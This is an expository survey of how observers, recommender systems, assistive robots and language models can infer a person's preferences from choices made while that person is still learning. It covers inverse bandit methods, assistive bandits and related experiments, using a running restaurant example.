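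Tests on past data support the same conclusion. Li and Tuzhilin added the curiosity measure to a standard recommendation system and checked how often its top ten suggestions included what the person chose next. This rate rose from 40.9 to 51.2 per cent on data from the review site Yelp, from 42.2 to 49.5 per cent on film ratings, and from 11.3 to 21.6 per cent on short videos. On the Yelp and short-video data, the system did best when it gave most of the weight to the curiosity score and little to the standard prediction of what people would like. This suggests that the curiosity score contains some information about taste.

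### The platform experiment

In 2021, Li and Tuzhilin tested the system for a month on a large Asian video platform. They randomly assigned 516,201 users to either the platform's existing recommendations or a version that also used a simplified curiosity score. Over nearly 27 million recommendations, the new version raised the click rate by 2.75 percentage points and the share of recommendations that led to a finished video by 1.97 points. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. The platform then adopted the system.

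Every 100 extra clicks came with about 72 extra finished videos, so the extra clicks did not mostly lead to videos that people quickly abandoned. The increase in viewing time is harder to interpret, because it amounts to about 26 extra minutes per extra click, while the average video lasts about three minutes. If people would have clicked on one recommendation in five anyway, each of those views would also have had to last more than three minutes longer. Perhaps the measure includes whatever people watched afterwards, or the new system recommended much longer videos.

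The random assignment gives good evidence that the new system increased engagement. It gives weaker evidence that curiosity was the reason, because the system may also have become better at finding videos that people liked. Li and Tuzhilin found larger gains among people with longer viewing histories and more recent activity. Their theory predicts this, but any system that learns from viewing records should work better with more of them.

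The effect also varied with age. The effect on the click rate was 11.5 percentage points higher among people under 30, and 13.8 points lower among people over 60, than among users who hadn't given their age. Li and Tuzhilin take this as a sign that older people explore less, which is consistent with the smaller information bonus that Phelps and colleagues measured in older adults. The difference could also mean that the system was worse at finding suitable videos for older people.

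### More viewing and lasting liking

Li and Tuzhilin measured no outcomes after the viewing. A person may click on a video to find out how a magic trick works, watch to the end, and not want to see another. The click and the completed view are good evidence that they wanted the answer, but the platform would be wrong to conclude that they like magic. Li and Tuzhilin mention headlines that withhold the key fact so that readers will click to learn it. A platform could raise clicks this way without offering anything that people liked more.

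Repeat choices are less informative here than in a restaurant because people seldom watch the same short video twice. The platform could instead check whether someone returns to the same creator or subject after several weeks, when the original question no longer matters. This can still mislead if each episode ends with a new mystery. It would also help to collect ratings after viewing and to ask people a month later whether they were glad they had watched.

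Other recommendation research also has to use engagement as a stand-in for satisfaction. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) studied when more varied recommendations stop being useful. They used about a million film ratings from 6,040 people and 19 million music-listening records from 1,000 people. For four recommendation methods, they compared how varied the suggestions were with how often they included the item the person chose next. More variety often improved the predictions little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. It stopped helping sooner for people with short histories.

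This is compatible with the bandit model, in which people who have tried little usually have the most to gain from exploring. The recommendation system lacks information about people with short histories, so its unfamiliar suggestions to them are more likely to be bad. A varied list also has fewer places for any one kind of film, so it is less likely to include the next choice of someone who keeps watching the same kind.

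Ayiku and colleagues worked with past records, so they could not see how people would have responded to the new suggestions. If a method recommended a film that someone would have loved but had never heard of, the test counted it as a miss. Testing against past choices therefore favours recommendations close to what people had already found for themselves.

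## Recovering rewards from someone who is still learning

A regular customer who orders soup every evening prefers it to eel, but an observer can't tell whether eel is 1 point worse or 30. Someone who is still learning reveals more about the size of that gap. Suppose two visitors both end up ordering nothing but soup, but one gave up on eel after two tries and the other kept going back to it for a month. The second visitor probably found it harder to tell which dish was better, so the gap is probably smaller for them. An observer who knows how a person explores can use that exploration as evidence of how much more they like one dish than the other.

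### The moment a learner gives up

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) worked out how much an observer can learn this way. In their inverse bandit problem, the observer sees only the choices and tries to estimate each option's gap, Δ, which is how far its average payoff falls short of the best option's. As before, the observer can learn only differences between payoffs from the choices.

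They first proved a limit that holds for every learner and every method of estimation. Suppose each option pays either 0 or 1, with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and the learner is expected to try a particular inferior option E[*n*] times. Then there is a second, similar bandit task such that, in at least one of the two tasks, the observer's average error for that option is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√E[*n*], 1).

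This minimum error is about 0.03 with 4 expected tries and about 0.006 with 100. Halving the minimum takes four times as many tries. That rate matters more than the specific values, because actual errors can be much larger.

The limit exists because the quality of the eel can affect a visitor's orders only through the eel dinners they have eaten, so an observer can't learn more about the eel from watching the orders than from tasting those dinners. Tasting all *n* of them would give the observer *n* noisy samples, and the average of *n* samples has a typical error proportional to 1/√*n*.

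Exploration helps an observer infer rewards only if the payoffs influence how long it lasts. A visitor might instead toss a coin every evening for a month to choose between soup and eel, then order whichever dish was better on average for the rest of the stay. The coin tosses don't depend on how the dishes taste, so the first month's orders reveal nothing about them, and the later orders show only which dish did better. Guo and colleagues point out that the average regret of this strategy, called explore-then-commit, can shrink to zero over a long game even though its choices never reveal how much better one option is than another. The instructed trials in the Horizon Task are also uninformative, because the experimenter chooses them in advance.

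### Why counting choices is not enough

Under many good learning rules, payoffs do have this influence. In a game of *T* choices, such a learner tries an inferior option a number of times roughly proportional to log *T* / Δ². An observer might therefore count the tries, *n*, and estimate the gap as

*C*√(log *T* / *n*),

where *C* is a constant. In a long game, the counts do put the options in the right order. But Guo and colleagues show that the estimated gaps don't settle on the true ones, however long the game lasts. As *T* grows, *n* grows in proportion to log *T*, so the ratio inside the square root stays about the same, and any error in *C* remains.

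The right value of *C* depends on how the learner explores. If one visitor gives uncertain dishes twice the bonus that another does, the first will try an equally inferior dish about four times as often. An observer who uses the same *C* for both will estimate the first visitor's gap to be half the second's.

Guo and colleagues instead use the learner's rule to work out what each switch implies. The simplest case is a learner who tries all the options in turn and drops any that is clearly worse. The learner allows each average a margin of error, which for payoffs with a standard deviation of τ points can be written as

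margin after *n* tries = τ√(2 log *T* / *n*).

The learner drops an option when its average trails the best one by more than two margins. Just before that, it trailed by less than two margins, and one more payoff changes the average only slightly, so the gap must be about two margins. For a visitor with 80 dinners and payoffs that vary by 8 points, the margin after *n* tries of a dish is 23.7/√*n*. If this visitor alternates between the dishes, the estimated gap is 11.8 points if they drop eel after 16 tries and 7.9 if they drop it after 36.

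A UCB learner uses the margin as its uncertainty bonus and never drops an option for good. The observer first assumes that the most frequently chosen dish, soup, is the best. The observer then finds the last eel order that preceded another soup order and calculates both dishes' margins at that point. The estimated gap is the eel's margin minus the soup's.

Suppose this last eel order is the visitor's fourth, and they have already ordered soup 64 times. Before the order, the margins were 13.7 points for eel and 3.0 for soup. The visitor chose eel, so its average can't have been more than 10.7 points below soup's. After the fourth eel dinner, eel's margin was 11.8 points. The visitor then went back to soup, so eel's average must have been at least 8.9 points below soup's, and the method uses this lower limit as its estimate. With so few tries, the fourth dinner could have changed eel's average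 by several points. After dozens of tries, the two limits are almost equal.

The average error of these estimators is at most a constant times √(log(E[*n*]√*K*) / E[*n*]), where *K* is the number of options. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this bound matches the theoretical limit. But a standard UCB learner tries inferior options so rarely that the estimates improve very slowly. The number of tries grows with the logarithm of the number of choices in the game, so getting four times as many tries would take 10¹² choices instead of 1,000.

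An observer can estimate rewards more accurately by watching a learner who explores more. Guo and colleagues simulated two UCB learners, one of which explored more than the other, in games of 500 to 5,000 choices. The observer's squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the learner's regret, so the more efficiently someone learns, the less an observer can discover about the options they reject. In a more realistic test, a UCB algorithm searched for the best of 20 ways to charge a battery, with lifetimes based on real experiments and physical simulations. The observer's estimates of battery life improved as the record of choices grew longer.

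In these tests, the observer knew both the learner's rule and the size of its margins. Guo and colleagues note that an observer who knows only the rule can still estimate the gaps relative to each other. The observer might learn that eel falls twice as far short of soup as dumplings do, but not whether the shortfalls are 2 and 1 points or 20 and 10.

### Learners who never stop making mistakes

An observer who doesn't know the learner's rule may learn nothing about the size of the gaps between options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that only the best option is recoverable in general, using the example of a learner who happens to pick the best option every time. This learner has no regret whether the other options are equally good or far worse, so an observer can't tell these cases apart.

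They also prove a more encouraging result about learners who follow the softmax rule with a known, fixed noise σ and whose payoff estimates become accurate over time. An observer can recover the gaps by counting these learners' choices. The estimated gap between two options is σ times the logarithm of the ratio of their counts.

Suppose a visitor with a noise of 4 points believes for the first ten dinners that eel is 2 points better than soup, and then realises that it is 4 points worse. After 80 dinners, the expected counts imply that eel is 3.1 points worse. After 1,000 dinners, they imply 3.9, because the first ten dinners are then only 1% of the record.

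Counting works here because a softmax learner keeps choosing inferior options at a steady rate that depends on the gap. A UCB learner chooses them less and less often, so the same record can imply very different gaps under the two rules. Suppose someone orders eel on 50 of 1,000 evenings, including one near the end. The gap is about 11.8 points if they follow the softmax rule with a noise of 4 points, but about 3.2 points if they follow the UCB rule with the margins from the earlier example, adjusted for 1,000 dinners.

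If they hate eel and order it by mistake on 5 per cent of evenings, the UCB estimate gets worse as the record grows. After 10,000 dinners the estimate is only 1.2 points, because the observer takes each mistake as a sign that eel is still worth checking. People keep making errors after they have learned, so an observer can't safely apply the UCB method to them unchanged.

### Recovering beliefs instead of payoffs

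A learner acts on beliefs, and one unlucky payoff can make them badly wrong. *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, by Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), therefore presents a way to estimate how much better the learner *believes* one option is at each point in the game. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) had already described a method for tracing an agent's changing beliefs without seeing the payoffs or having to assume that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

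Petriconi and colleagues study learners who choose at random, with probabilities that approximate those of Thompson sampling. Let *m*(*k*) be the learner's estimate of option *k*'s payoff, and *s*(*k*) the standard deviation of the learner's beliefs about it. The probability of choosing option *k* is

*q*(*k*) = *v*((*m*(*k*) − κ) / *s*(*k*)),

where *v* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal curve. The threshold κ is the same for every option and takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

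To work backward, the observer applies the inverse of the curve to each probability, which gives *z*(*k*) = *v*⁻¹(*q*(*k*)). Rearranging the formula then gives *m*(*k*) = κ + *s*(*k*)*z*(*k*). The observer doesn't know κ, but it cancels out when they compare two options:

*m*(1) − *m*(2) = *s*(1)*z*(1) − *s*(2)*z*(2).

The observer also needs the values of *s*. If the payoffs and the learner's prior beliefs are both normally distributed, *s* depends on the prior, the noise in the payoffs and the number of tries, but not on what the payoffs were. An observer who knows the prior and the noise can therefore calculate *s* from the record of choices.

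Suppose a learner picks option 1 with probability 0.7 and option 2 with probability 0.3. On the normal curve, the corresponding values of *z* are 0.524 and −0.524. If the belief standard deviations are 0.3 for option 1 and 0.5 for option 2, the learner believes that option 1 is better by

0.3 × 0.524 + 0.5 × 0.524 = 0.42.

If both standard deviations are 0.1, the believed gap is 0.10. When the prior and the payoffs each have a standard deviation of 1, the first case arises after about 10 tries of option 1 and 3 of option 2, and the second after 99 tries of each. The more uncertain the learner is, the larger the advantage they need to see before choosing one option 70 per cent of the time. The usual logistic rule with fixed noise would give the same gap in both cases.

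With the normal curve, this corrects the shrinkage that random exploration causes, but with two options it does not correct for an information bonus. The normal curve gives equal probabilities to two options that seem equally good, even if the learner knows far less about one of them. For example, the visitor expects eel to be 4 points worse than soup but orders it 62 per cent of the time because of a bonus. If the belief standard deviations are 10 points for eel and 2 for soup, the observer will conclude that the visitor believes eel is 3.7 points *better*. The curve that Petriconi and colleagues use in their main simulations favours the more uncertain of two equally good options. With that curve, the observer's estimate falls to 1.8 points, still in favour of eel.

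The normal curve doesn't match Thompson sampling exactly either. With two options, it divides the believed gap by the sum of the standard deviations, whereas exact Thompson sampling divides it by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a Thompson sampler with the probabilities and standard deviations of the first example, the believed gap would be 0.31, not 0.42.

### Why the inversion fails once choices settle

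The observer also has to know the learner's choice probabilities, and a single choice reveals very little about them. Petriconi and colleagues therefore consider learners who update their beliefs only after a batch of choices, so that the observer can estimate the probabilities from how often each option is chosen within a batch. For four options and 20,000 choices in batches of 500, their formula guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that every estimated probability is within about 9 percentage points of the true one. With batches of 2,000, the margin is about 4 points. However, people making everyday choices, such as what to order at a restaurant, are unlikely to make 500 of them before updating their beliefs.

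Small errors in the probabilities matter most when the learner has nearly made up their mind. Estimating a probability of 0.30 as 0.29 changes *z* by only 0.03, but estimating 0.02 as 0.01 changes it by 0.27. If the learner never chooses an option during a batch, the estimated probability is zero and the inferred believed gap is infinite. Once someone orders soup almost every night, a wide range of beliefs about eel would produce nearly the same orders.

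Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner picks something other than their most frequent choice and both options have at least a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. As the learner settles on one option, the share of usable rounds falls towards zero.

Their main simulations used four options with average payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 1. When the observer knew the exact probabilities and the learner followed the assumed rule, the method recovered the believed gaps almost perfectly. When the observer had to estimate the probabilities from batches, larger batches generally gave smaller errors.

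The researchers also applied the method to three learners who followed other rules, again with exact probabilities. With two or four options, it worked best for Thompson sampling and worst for a rule called Maillard sampling. But these tests used a minimum probability of 0.4, so a round counted only if the learner was almost undecided between two options. A round with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would have been excluded. With eight options, hardly any rounds qualified, and Petriconi and colleagues warn that the low overall error there does not mean the method worked better.

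In another test, the observer misjudged how uncertain the learner initially was about one option. The resulting errors were largest early in the game and generally shrank as the learner gained experience. This is a drawback for the method because the learner's choices are also most informative about their beliefs in the early rounds.

### Treating a learner as an expert

Observers usually make the cruder mistake of assuming that the person has nothing left to learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested the effect of this assumption in simulations. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid in which two squares gave rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, so there were 25 possible combinations. The observer initially gave each combination a probability of 4 per cent and updated these probabilities after watching the agent's moves.

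The agent started out ignorant and learned from its rewards by Q-learning, a standard method that updates an estimate of each move's value. The observer treated the agent as noisily optimal. After 181 trips through the grid, the probability the observer gave the true combination, averaged over 150 runs, was barely above the original 4 per cent. The observer could have stayed undecided, but may instead have become confident in a wrong answer in many runs.

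The opposite mistake, treating an expert as a learner, gave results that were about as bad. The observer did better when it knew that the agent was learning but had the details wrong. Giles and Chan varied λ, a setting that controls how strongly later rewards affect the agent's estimates of its earlier moves. When the agent's λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true combination a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. A probability of 20 per cent is five times the starting probability, but it still leaves most of the probability on wrong answers.

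The observer who mistook the learner for an expert did worst with the earliest trips and better as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common method of letting people practise before collecting data on their preferences. But practice also removes information that an observer with the right model could use.

In another of their examples, an agent chooses between two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. The less reliable the buttons are, the less an observer can learn from an expert's choices about which fruit it likes. If both buttons give each fruit half the time, the observer learns nothing, because an expert has no reason to prefer either button. But a learner doesn't know the odds, so if it gets an apple and then tends to press the same button again, it probably likes apples. The observer has to see which fruit the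 agent received, but doesn't need to know how much the agent enjoyed it.

In the grid, too, learners revealed more than experts when both chose noisily, but less when both chose more consistently, so watching a learner is not generally better.

### The nearest test on people

All of these experiments used simulated learners. Guo and colleagues leave human learners to future work, as do Giles and Chan. No one seems to have published a test of an inverse bandit method on people's choices in a bandit task. The closest evidence comes from online advertising auctions.

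*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proposed a way to estimate how much advertisers value a click without assuming that they have already found their best bids. The method assumes only that advertisers learn well enough to keep their regret low, where regret is how much more they would have earned by making the best single bid throughout. The observer calculates this regret for each possible value of a click and chooses the value that makes it smallest.

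Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people who played advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. The experimenters randomly assigned each player a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. They excluded the first half of each session from the analysis as a learning period.

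The regret method's typical error was about 23 per cent under one set of payment rules and 26 per cent under another. Under the first set, bidding one's true value was always the best strategy, and averaging each person's bids worked as well as the regret method. Under the second, the regret method did somewhat better than two standard alternatives, though it was reliably better than only one of them.

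The errors were largest for players with low values. Under the second set of rules, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37 per cent on average, putting it at about 29 coins instead of 21. That is higher than the next group's true value. Low-value players should usually have accepted the worst advertising positions, but they kept bidding too much, perhaps because losing frustrated them. Players were assigned their values at random, so this behaviour must have come from their position in the auction, not their personalities. An observer who assumed that they were minimising regret would mistake their overbidding for a higher value.

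Nisan and Noti's later paper, *A “Quantal Regret” Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, instead assumes only that people are more likely to act in ways that lead to low regret. This version was consistently more precise on the auction data and on data from simple two-player games.

These results suggest that an observer can learn something about people's values from their imperfect learning. But the auction observer has a large advantage over one in a restaurant, because they know the rules and everyone's bids and can calculate what a different bid would have earned. The restaurant observer can't calculate what the visitor would have gained by ordering eel, because that is what they are trying to find out.

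### What an observer doesn't know about a person

The best of these methods depend on knowing the learner's rule, which an observer of people also lacks. The bonus people gave to each point of uncertainty was about four times larger in one of the bandit studies described earlier than in another. If an observer used the larger bonus to set the margins for someone who had the smaller one, every estimated gap would be about four times too big.

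People may also stop choosing an option for reasons that none of these rules include. A visitor who stops ordering eel three days before leaving may have too little time left to benefit from trying it again, but the UCB method would treat this as evidence that eel is worse. Someone who repeats orders out of habit would seem to have rejected everything else on the menu.

Calculating a learner's uncertainty from the number of tries assumes that they remember every payoff and learn from it accurately. A visitor who has half forgotten last month's eel is less certain about it than the observer thinks. A 70 per cent preference for soup would then indicate a larger gap in believed value than the observer calculates.

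Estimating the person's rule is difficult even for researchers who see the payoffs as well as the choices. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting a common family of learning models to such data is not a convex problem, so a search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They propose a simpler, convex approximation that is faster to solve, but it still uses the payoffs. An observer who sees only the choices has to estimate the payoffs as well as the rule, and has less information to do it with.

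Researchers could test these methods on people by taking an existing bandit task with known payoffs, hiding those payoffs from the estimation method, and checking how well it recovers them. The task would need long games with stable average payoffs, which rules out many existing data sets. Games in the Horizon Task and Gershman's task are too short. Restless bandits are long enough, but their drifting payoffs give players another reason to return to an option.

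## How people, assistants and language models read exploratory choices

People often infer each other's tastes, usually without knowing the payoffs or the other person's learning rule. A friend who hears that the visitor ordered eel has to judge whether the visitor likes eel or was just trying it, and an assistant that orders the visitor's dinner has to make the same judgment.

### What human observers infer

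Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students 47 imaginary choices. Some students saw choices between bags of candy, and others between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked, or could tolerate, a particular item, X.

The researchers compared these rankings with a model that assumes the chooser is noisily optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. In one worked example, the observer starts by giving a 40 per cent chance that a person values candy X highly. If the person picks X over one other candy, the chance rises to 51 per cent. If they pick a bag with X and a second candy over a bag with a single candy, it rises only to 45 per cent, because they may have wanted the second candy. The model's rankings correlated with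 the students' average rankings at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

In another of the experiments, 30 people judged that someone who made the same choice several times liked X more than someone who made it once. If choosers never made mistakes, the repeated choices would add no evidence about how much they liked X. So human observers reason much like the noisily optimal observer in the earlier sections.

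Nothing in these scenarios suggested that the choosers were trying unfamiliar candy, so the experiments don't show how people interpret exploration. But the model implies that people should treat information as another possible reason for a choice, like the second candy in the bag. Someone who orders eel for the first time also finds out what it tastes like, so the order is weaker evidence that they expect to enjoy it.

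To make this allowance, an observer must first notice that the person is trying to learn something. People can often tell by watching. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to work out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people then watched two silent videos of the same volunteer and judged which showed the attempt to learn the number and which the shape. They were right 76 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by guessing. When the box held the same objects in both rounds, so that only the volunteer's aim differed, they were right 64 per cent of the time. When asked why the people in the videos were shaking boxes, 75 per cent of observers mentioned a search for information.

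Croom, Zhou and Firestone later showed 100 observers videos of people shaking a box either to learn about its contents or to do something to them, such as shuffling them (*Learning or doing?*, 2024). Observers could tell the two apart even when told only that some videos showed "learning" and others "doing".

An order of eel looks the same whatever the reason for it, so the visitor's friend would need other clues, such as knowing that the visitor has never tasted eel and is staying for three months. People may be able to use such clues. According to a review by Schulz, Tenenbaum and their co-authors, children and adults assume that others pursue the rewards they *expect*, and infer what people know as well as what they want.

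None of these experiments tested whether observers infer less liking from a choice when they know the person is exploring, and there may be no direct test yet. Researchers could easily run one by describing the same first order of eel to two groups, telling one that the visitor placed it on the second of ninety evenings and the other that the visitor placed it on the last, and asking both how much the visitor likes eel. Observers who allow for exploration should infer less liking from the order on the second evening.

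### A robot that takes requests

An assistant also has to act on what it infers. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, a person asks for an option in each round, and a robot decides whether to provide that option or a different one. The person then sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the request and the option it provided.

If the person already knows what the options are worth, a very simple robot does well. It provides whatever the person has requested most often so far. Suppose each request is independent of the others and the person asks for the best option most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected total regret, however long the game lasts, is at most the sum, over the inferior options, of

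Δ(*k*) / (√*f*(best) − √*f*(*k*))²,

where Δ(*k*) is how far option *k* falls short of the best one and *f* is how often the person asks for an option. Take the regular customer who likes soup 8 points more than eel and asks for it on 73 per cent of evenings. The limit is about 71 points. Without the robot, the customer's mistakes cost 2.2 points per dinner on average, so they would lose that much in about 33 dinners and go on losing more.

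The same robot can fail a learner. Suppose soup always gives 60 points, while eel averages 70 but varies from plate to plate with a standard deviation of 8. The visitor tries eel first and from then on asks for whichever dish has the higher average so far. The first plate of eel has an 11 per cent chance of giving less than 60 points, in which case the visitor asks for soup next. Each dish now has one request, and if the robot settles ties by following the latest request, it serves soup. Eating soup doesn't change the visitor's average for eel, so they keep asking for soup, which leads the count from then on. The visitor loses an average of 10 points at every remaining dinner.

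Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of trap exists for a greedy learner, who always asks for the option that looks best. A greedy visitor would also get stuck without a robot, but a better robot could free them. It might serve eel on the 4th, 9th, 16th and 25th evenings, and so on, whatever the visitor requests. These evenings become rarer, so the enjoyment lost to them, averaged over all evenings, shrinks towards zero. But they never stop, so the visitor eventually learns how much they like eel and starts asking for it. On other evenings the robot can still follow the most frequent request. The proof requires only that the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far. A real assistant would presumably suggest the eel instead of imposing it.

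In another version, Chan and colleagues used trial and error to train robots that could either choose an option themselves or let the person choose. A robot trained with learners first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, then stuck with the apparent favourite. A robot trained with someone who already knew the payoffs skipped the first stage.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

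Some learners make poor choices that still reveal a lot. For example, a win-stay, lose-shift learner asks for the same dish after a good dinner and switches after a bad one. If eel is good on 80 per cent of evenings and soup on 40 per cent, this learner will order soup on a quarter of evenings forever, because they switch to it after every bad plate of eel.

But the robot can tell from each request whether the last dinner was good. After being served eel, the visitor asks for eel again if it was good and for something else if it was bad. The robot therefore knows every payoff and can follow the best possible strategy for the bandit task itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this learner with help had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help.

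More generally, the robot can choose well only if the requests contain enough information about which option is best. If any of 16 dishes is equally likely to be the visitor's favourite, the requests must supply at least 2.6 of the 4 bits needed to identify it with certainty for the robot to serve the wrong dish at most 10 per cent of the time. Across twelve simulated learners, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best option had lower regret with the robot's help (correlation −0.82). Less random versions of the same learning rule also tended to be easier to help. Random exploration may therefore make a person harder to help as well as harder to understand.

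### Helping with the wrong model of the learner

Chan and colleagues also tested robots that used a wrong model of how the person chose. The table shows how much the robot changed the total payoff over 50 rounds, each paying 0 or 1, compared with the person choosing alone.

| How the person actually chooses | Robot knows this rule | Robot assumes the person knows the payoffs | Robot assumes a mostly greedy learner |
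|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Uncertainty bonus plus softmax noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew the payoffs did harm in four of the five cases. The exception was the rule with an uncertainty bonus and noise, which Chan and colleagues included as a model of human behaviour. The robot still helped this learner, though only about half as much as one using the right model. The simulations are therefore weaker evidence that the usual assumption would harm real people than the other four cases suggest.

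A robot that knows someone is learning can still lower their payoff if it assumes the wrong kind of learner. One that mistook the learner with the uncertainty bonus for a win-stay, lose-shift learner reduced that learner's payoff by 1.19, so it would have done better to assume the learner knew the payoffs. The safest mistake was to assume a mostly greedy learner. This helped every learner except the Gittins learner, which already chose so well that no robot improved on it.

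Wrongly assuming that the person knew the payoffs also misled a robot that only watched. For three of the five kinds of learner, its estimate of the payoffs was worse after five choices than before it saw any. All these learners were computer programs, and Chan and colleagues recommend research on how people learn.

### Recommendations for people who are still learning

Later work extended the idea to other kinds of help. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), the robot sees the payoffs too and corrects for the person's excessive dislike of risk.

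A recommendation system usually sees only whether someone accepts its suggestion. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who keeps a range of plausible values for each option and turns a suggestion down only if some other option is clearly better. When this user accepts a suggestion of eel, the system learns only that they haven't ruled it out. A refusal is more informative, because the user must have concluded that another dish is better.

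Early refusals are unreliable, though, because the user may have been unlucky with a good dish. The system that Yao and colleagues propose therefore collects many acceptances before it starts dropping the options the user refuses. For one type of user in their model, with ten options, their guarantee requires 400 initial acceptances for a 5 per cent risk of picking the wrong favourite, and 2,000 for a 1 per cent risk. If the system could observe the payoffs, reducing the risk from 5 to 1 per cent would take only about 1.5 times as many trials, instead of five times. Yao and colleagues prove that no system that observes only the user's decisions can avoid this steeper increase in trials.

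In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the system offers two items at a time and records which one the user picks. The user's choices may include a bonus for unfamiliar items, a penalty for them, or neither. The paper explains why an observer can't treat the resulting errors as ordinary noise. A user who underrates the best item will turn it down, learn nothing about it and turn it down again. The system may then stop offering the item because of the repeated refusals.

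The system can still learn what the user likes, provided the user's own estimates keep improving. When they improve quickly, the system's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds double the regret. Regret grows faster when the user learns more slowly. If the user's estimates never settle on the truth, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the recommendations may never improve on average. The experiments in this paper also used simulated users.

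Some newer research on AI assistants leaves this difficulty out. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the person in its model acts on a goal they already know. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. The person in their model sees the current preference at the start of each round.

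In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, a person's preference can change over time, but the guarantees hold only if earlier rounds don't affect later preferences. They prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits when earlier rounds do have an effect. The guarantees therefore don't cover a learner described as someone whose preference changes with each new belief, because those beliefs depend on what the assistant has already served.

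### Language models as observers

A language-model assistant may have no formal model of the person it is helping, only assumptions about people that come from its training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the predictions of GPT-4o and other models of the time with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made, and in particular choices closer to maximising expected value. But when the models inferred preferences from people's choices, their inferences correlated highly with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others are rational.

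If a model treats people as maximising the expected value of each choice in isolation, it should infer from an order of eel that the visitor expects to enjoy eel more than soup. A model that uses a broader definition of rationality might allow for exploration, which is sensible early in a long stay. Liu and colleagues' results don't show which of these ways today's models interpret the choices of someone who is still learning.

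Researchers have more recently tested whether models can learn a user's preferences over several interactions. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models fell far short of an ideal Bayesian observer but improved greatly after training to imitate its predictions. The follow-up paper *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes their main task. An assistant recommends flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and has to infer from the user's choices how much weight the user gives each feature.

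In this task, only the assistant is uncertain. The user already knows how much a short flight is worth to them, so they have no reason to pick a long one to find out. *Value of Information* (2026), which also uses flight choices, states this assumption in one of its prompts, where the user tells the model, "My preferences are fixed; infer them and choose." A model could score perfectly on such a test and still mistake a trial order for a lasting preference.

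*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* tests a skill closer to what an observer of exploration needs. It gives a model the path a learner has taken through a network of rewards, and the model has to reveal one connection that would help the learner find a better path. The paper compares the models' choices with those of a teacher who works out which connections the learner doesn't know about, and with those of teachers who use simpler rules. Researchers could adapt this design by showing a model a series of restaurant orders and asking what the customer liked and what they were still unsure about.

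Exploring well is a different skill from interpreting someone else's exploration. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models search for the one button out of four that lit up red 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. Choices made during the search earned nothing, so the researchers could assess how well players gathered evidence separately from how well they used it. With extended reasoning, several models used the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at gathering it. No one in the study had to interpret another player's choices.

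### Three restaurant requests on a long trip

Suppose someone at the start of a three-month trip asks a language-model assistant for a Georgian restaurant on Monday, an Ethiopian one on Tuesday and a Peruvian one on Wednesday. They have never eaten any of these cuisines and usually eat Italian food, which is just as easy to find. The assistant can save notes about its users and has to decide whether to record that this person prefers unfamiliar food.

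We can calculate what the assistant should conclude under different assumptions. The values here are invented, and nobody has measured them in a real assistant. Before the first request, the assistant considers it equally likely that the traveller expects to enjoy an unfamiliar cuisine 8 points less than Italian food, 4 points less, the same, 4 points more or 8 points more.

One version of the assistant assumes that the traveller isn't exploring and has a decision noise of 4 points. If the traveller expected to enjoy unfamiliar food 8 points less than familiar food, they would then make three such requests in a row only 0.2 per cent of the time, so the assistant practically rules out that expectation. The other version allows for an information bonus and decision noise of 8 points each, the illustrative values from the earlier examples. The same traveller would then make the three requests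 12.5 per cent of the time, so the assistant still considers that expectation possible.

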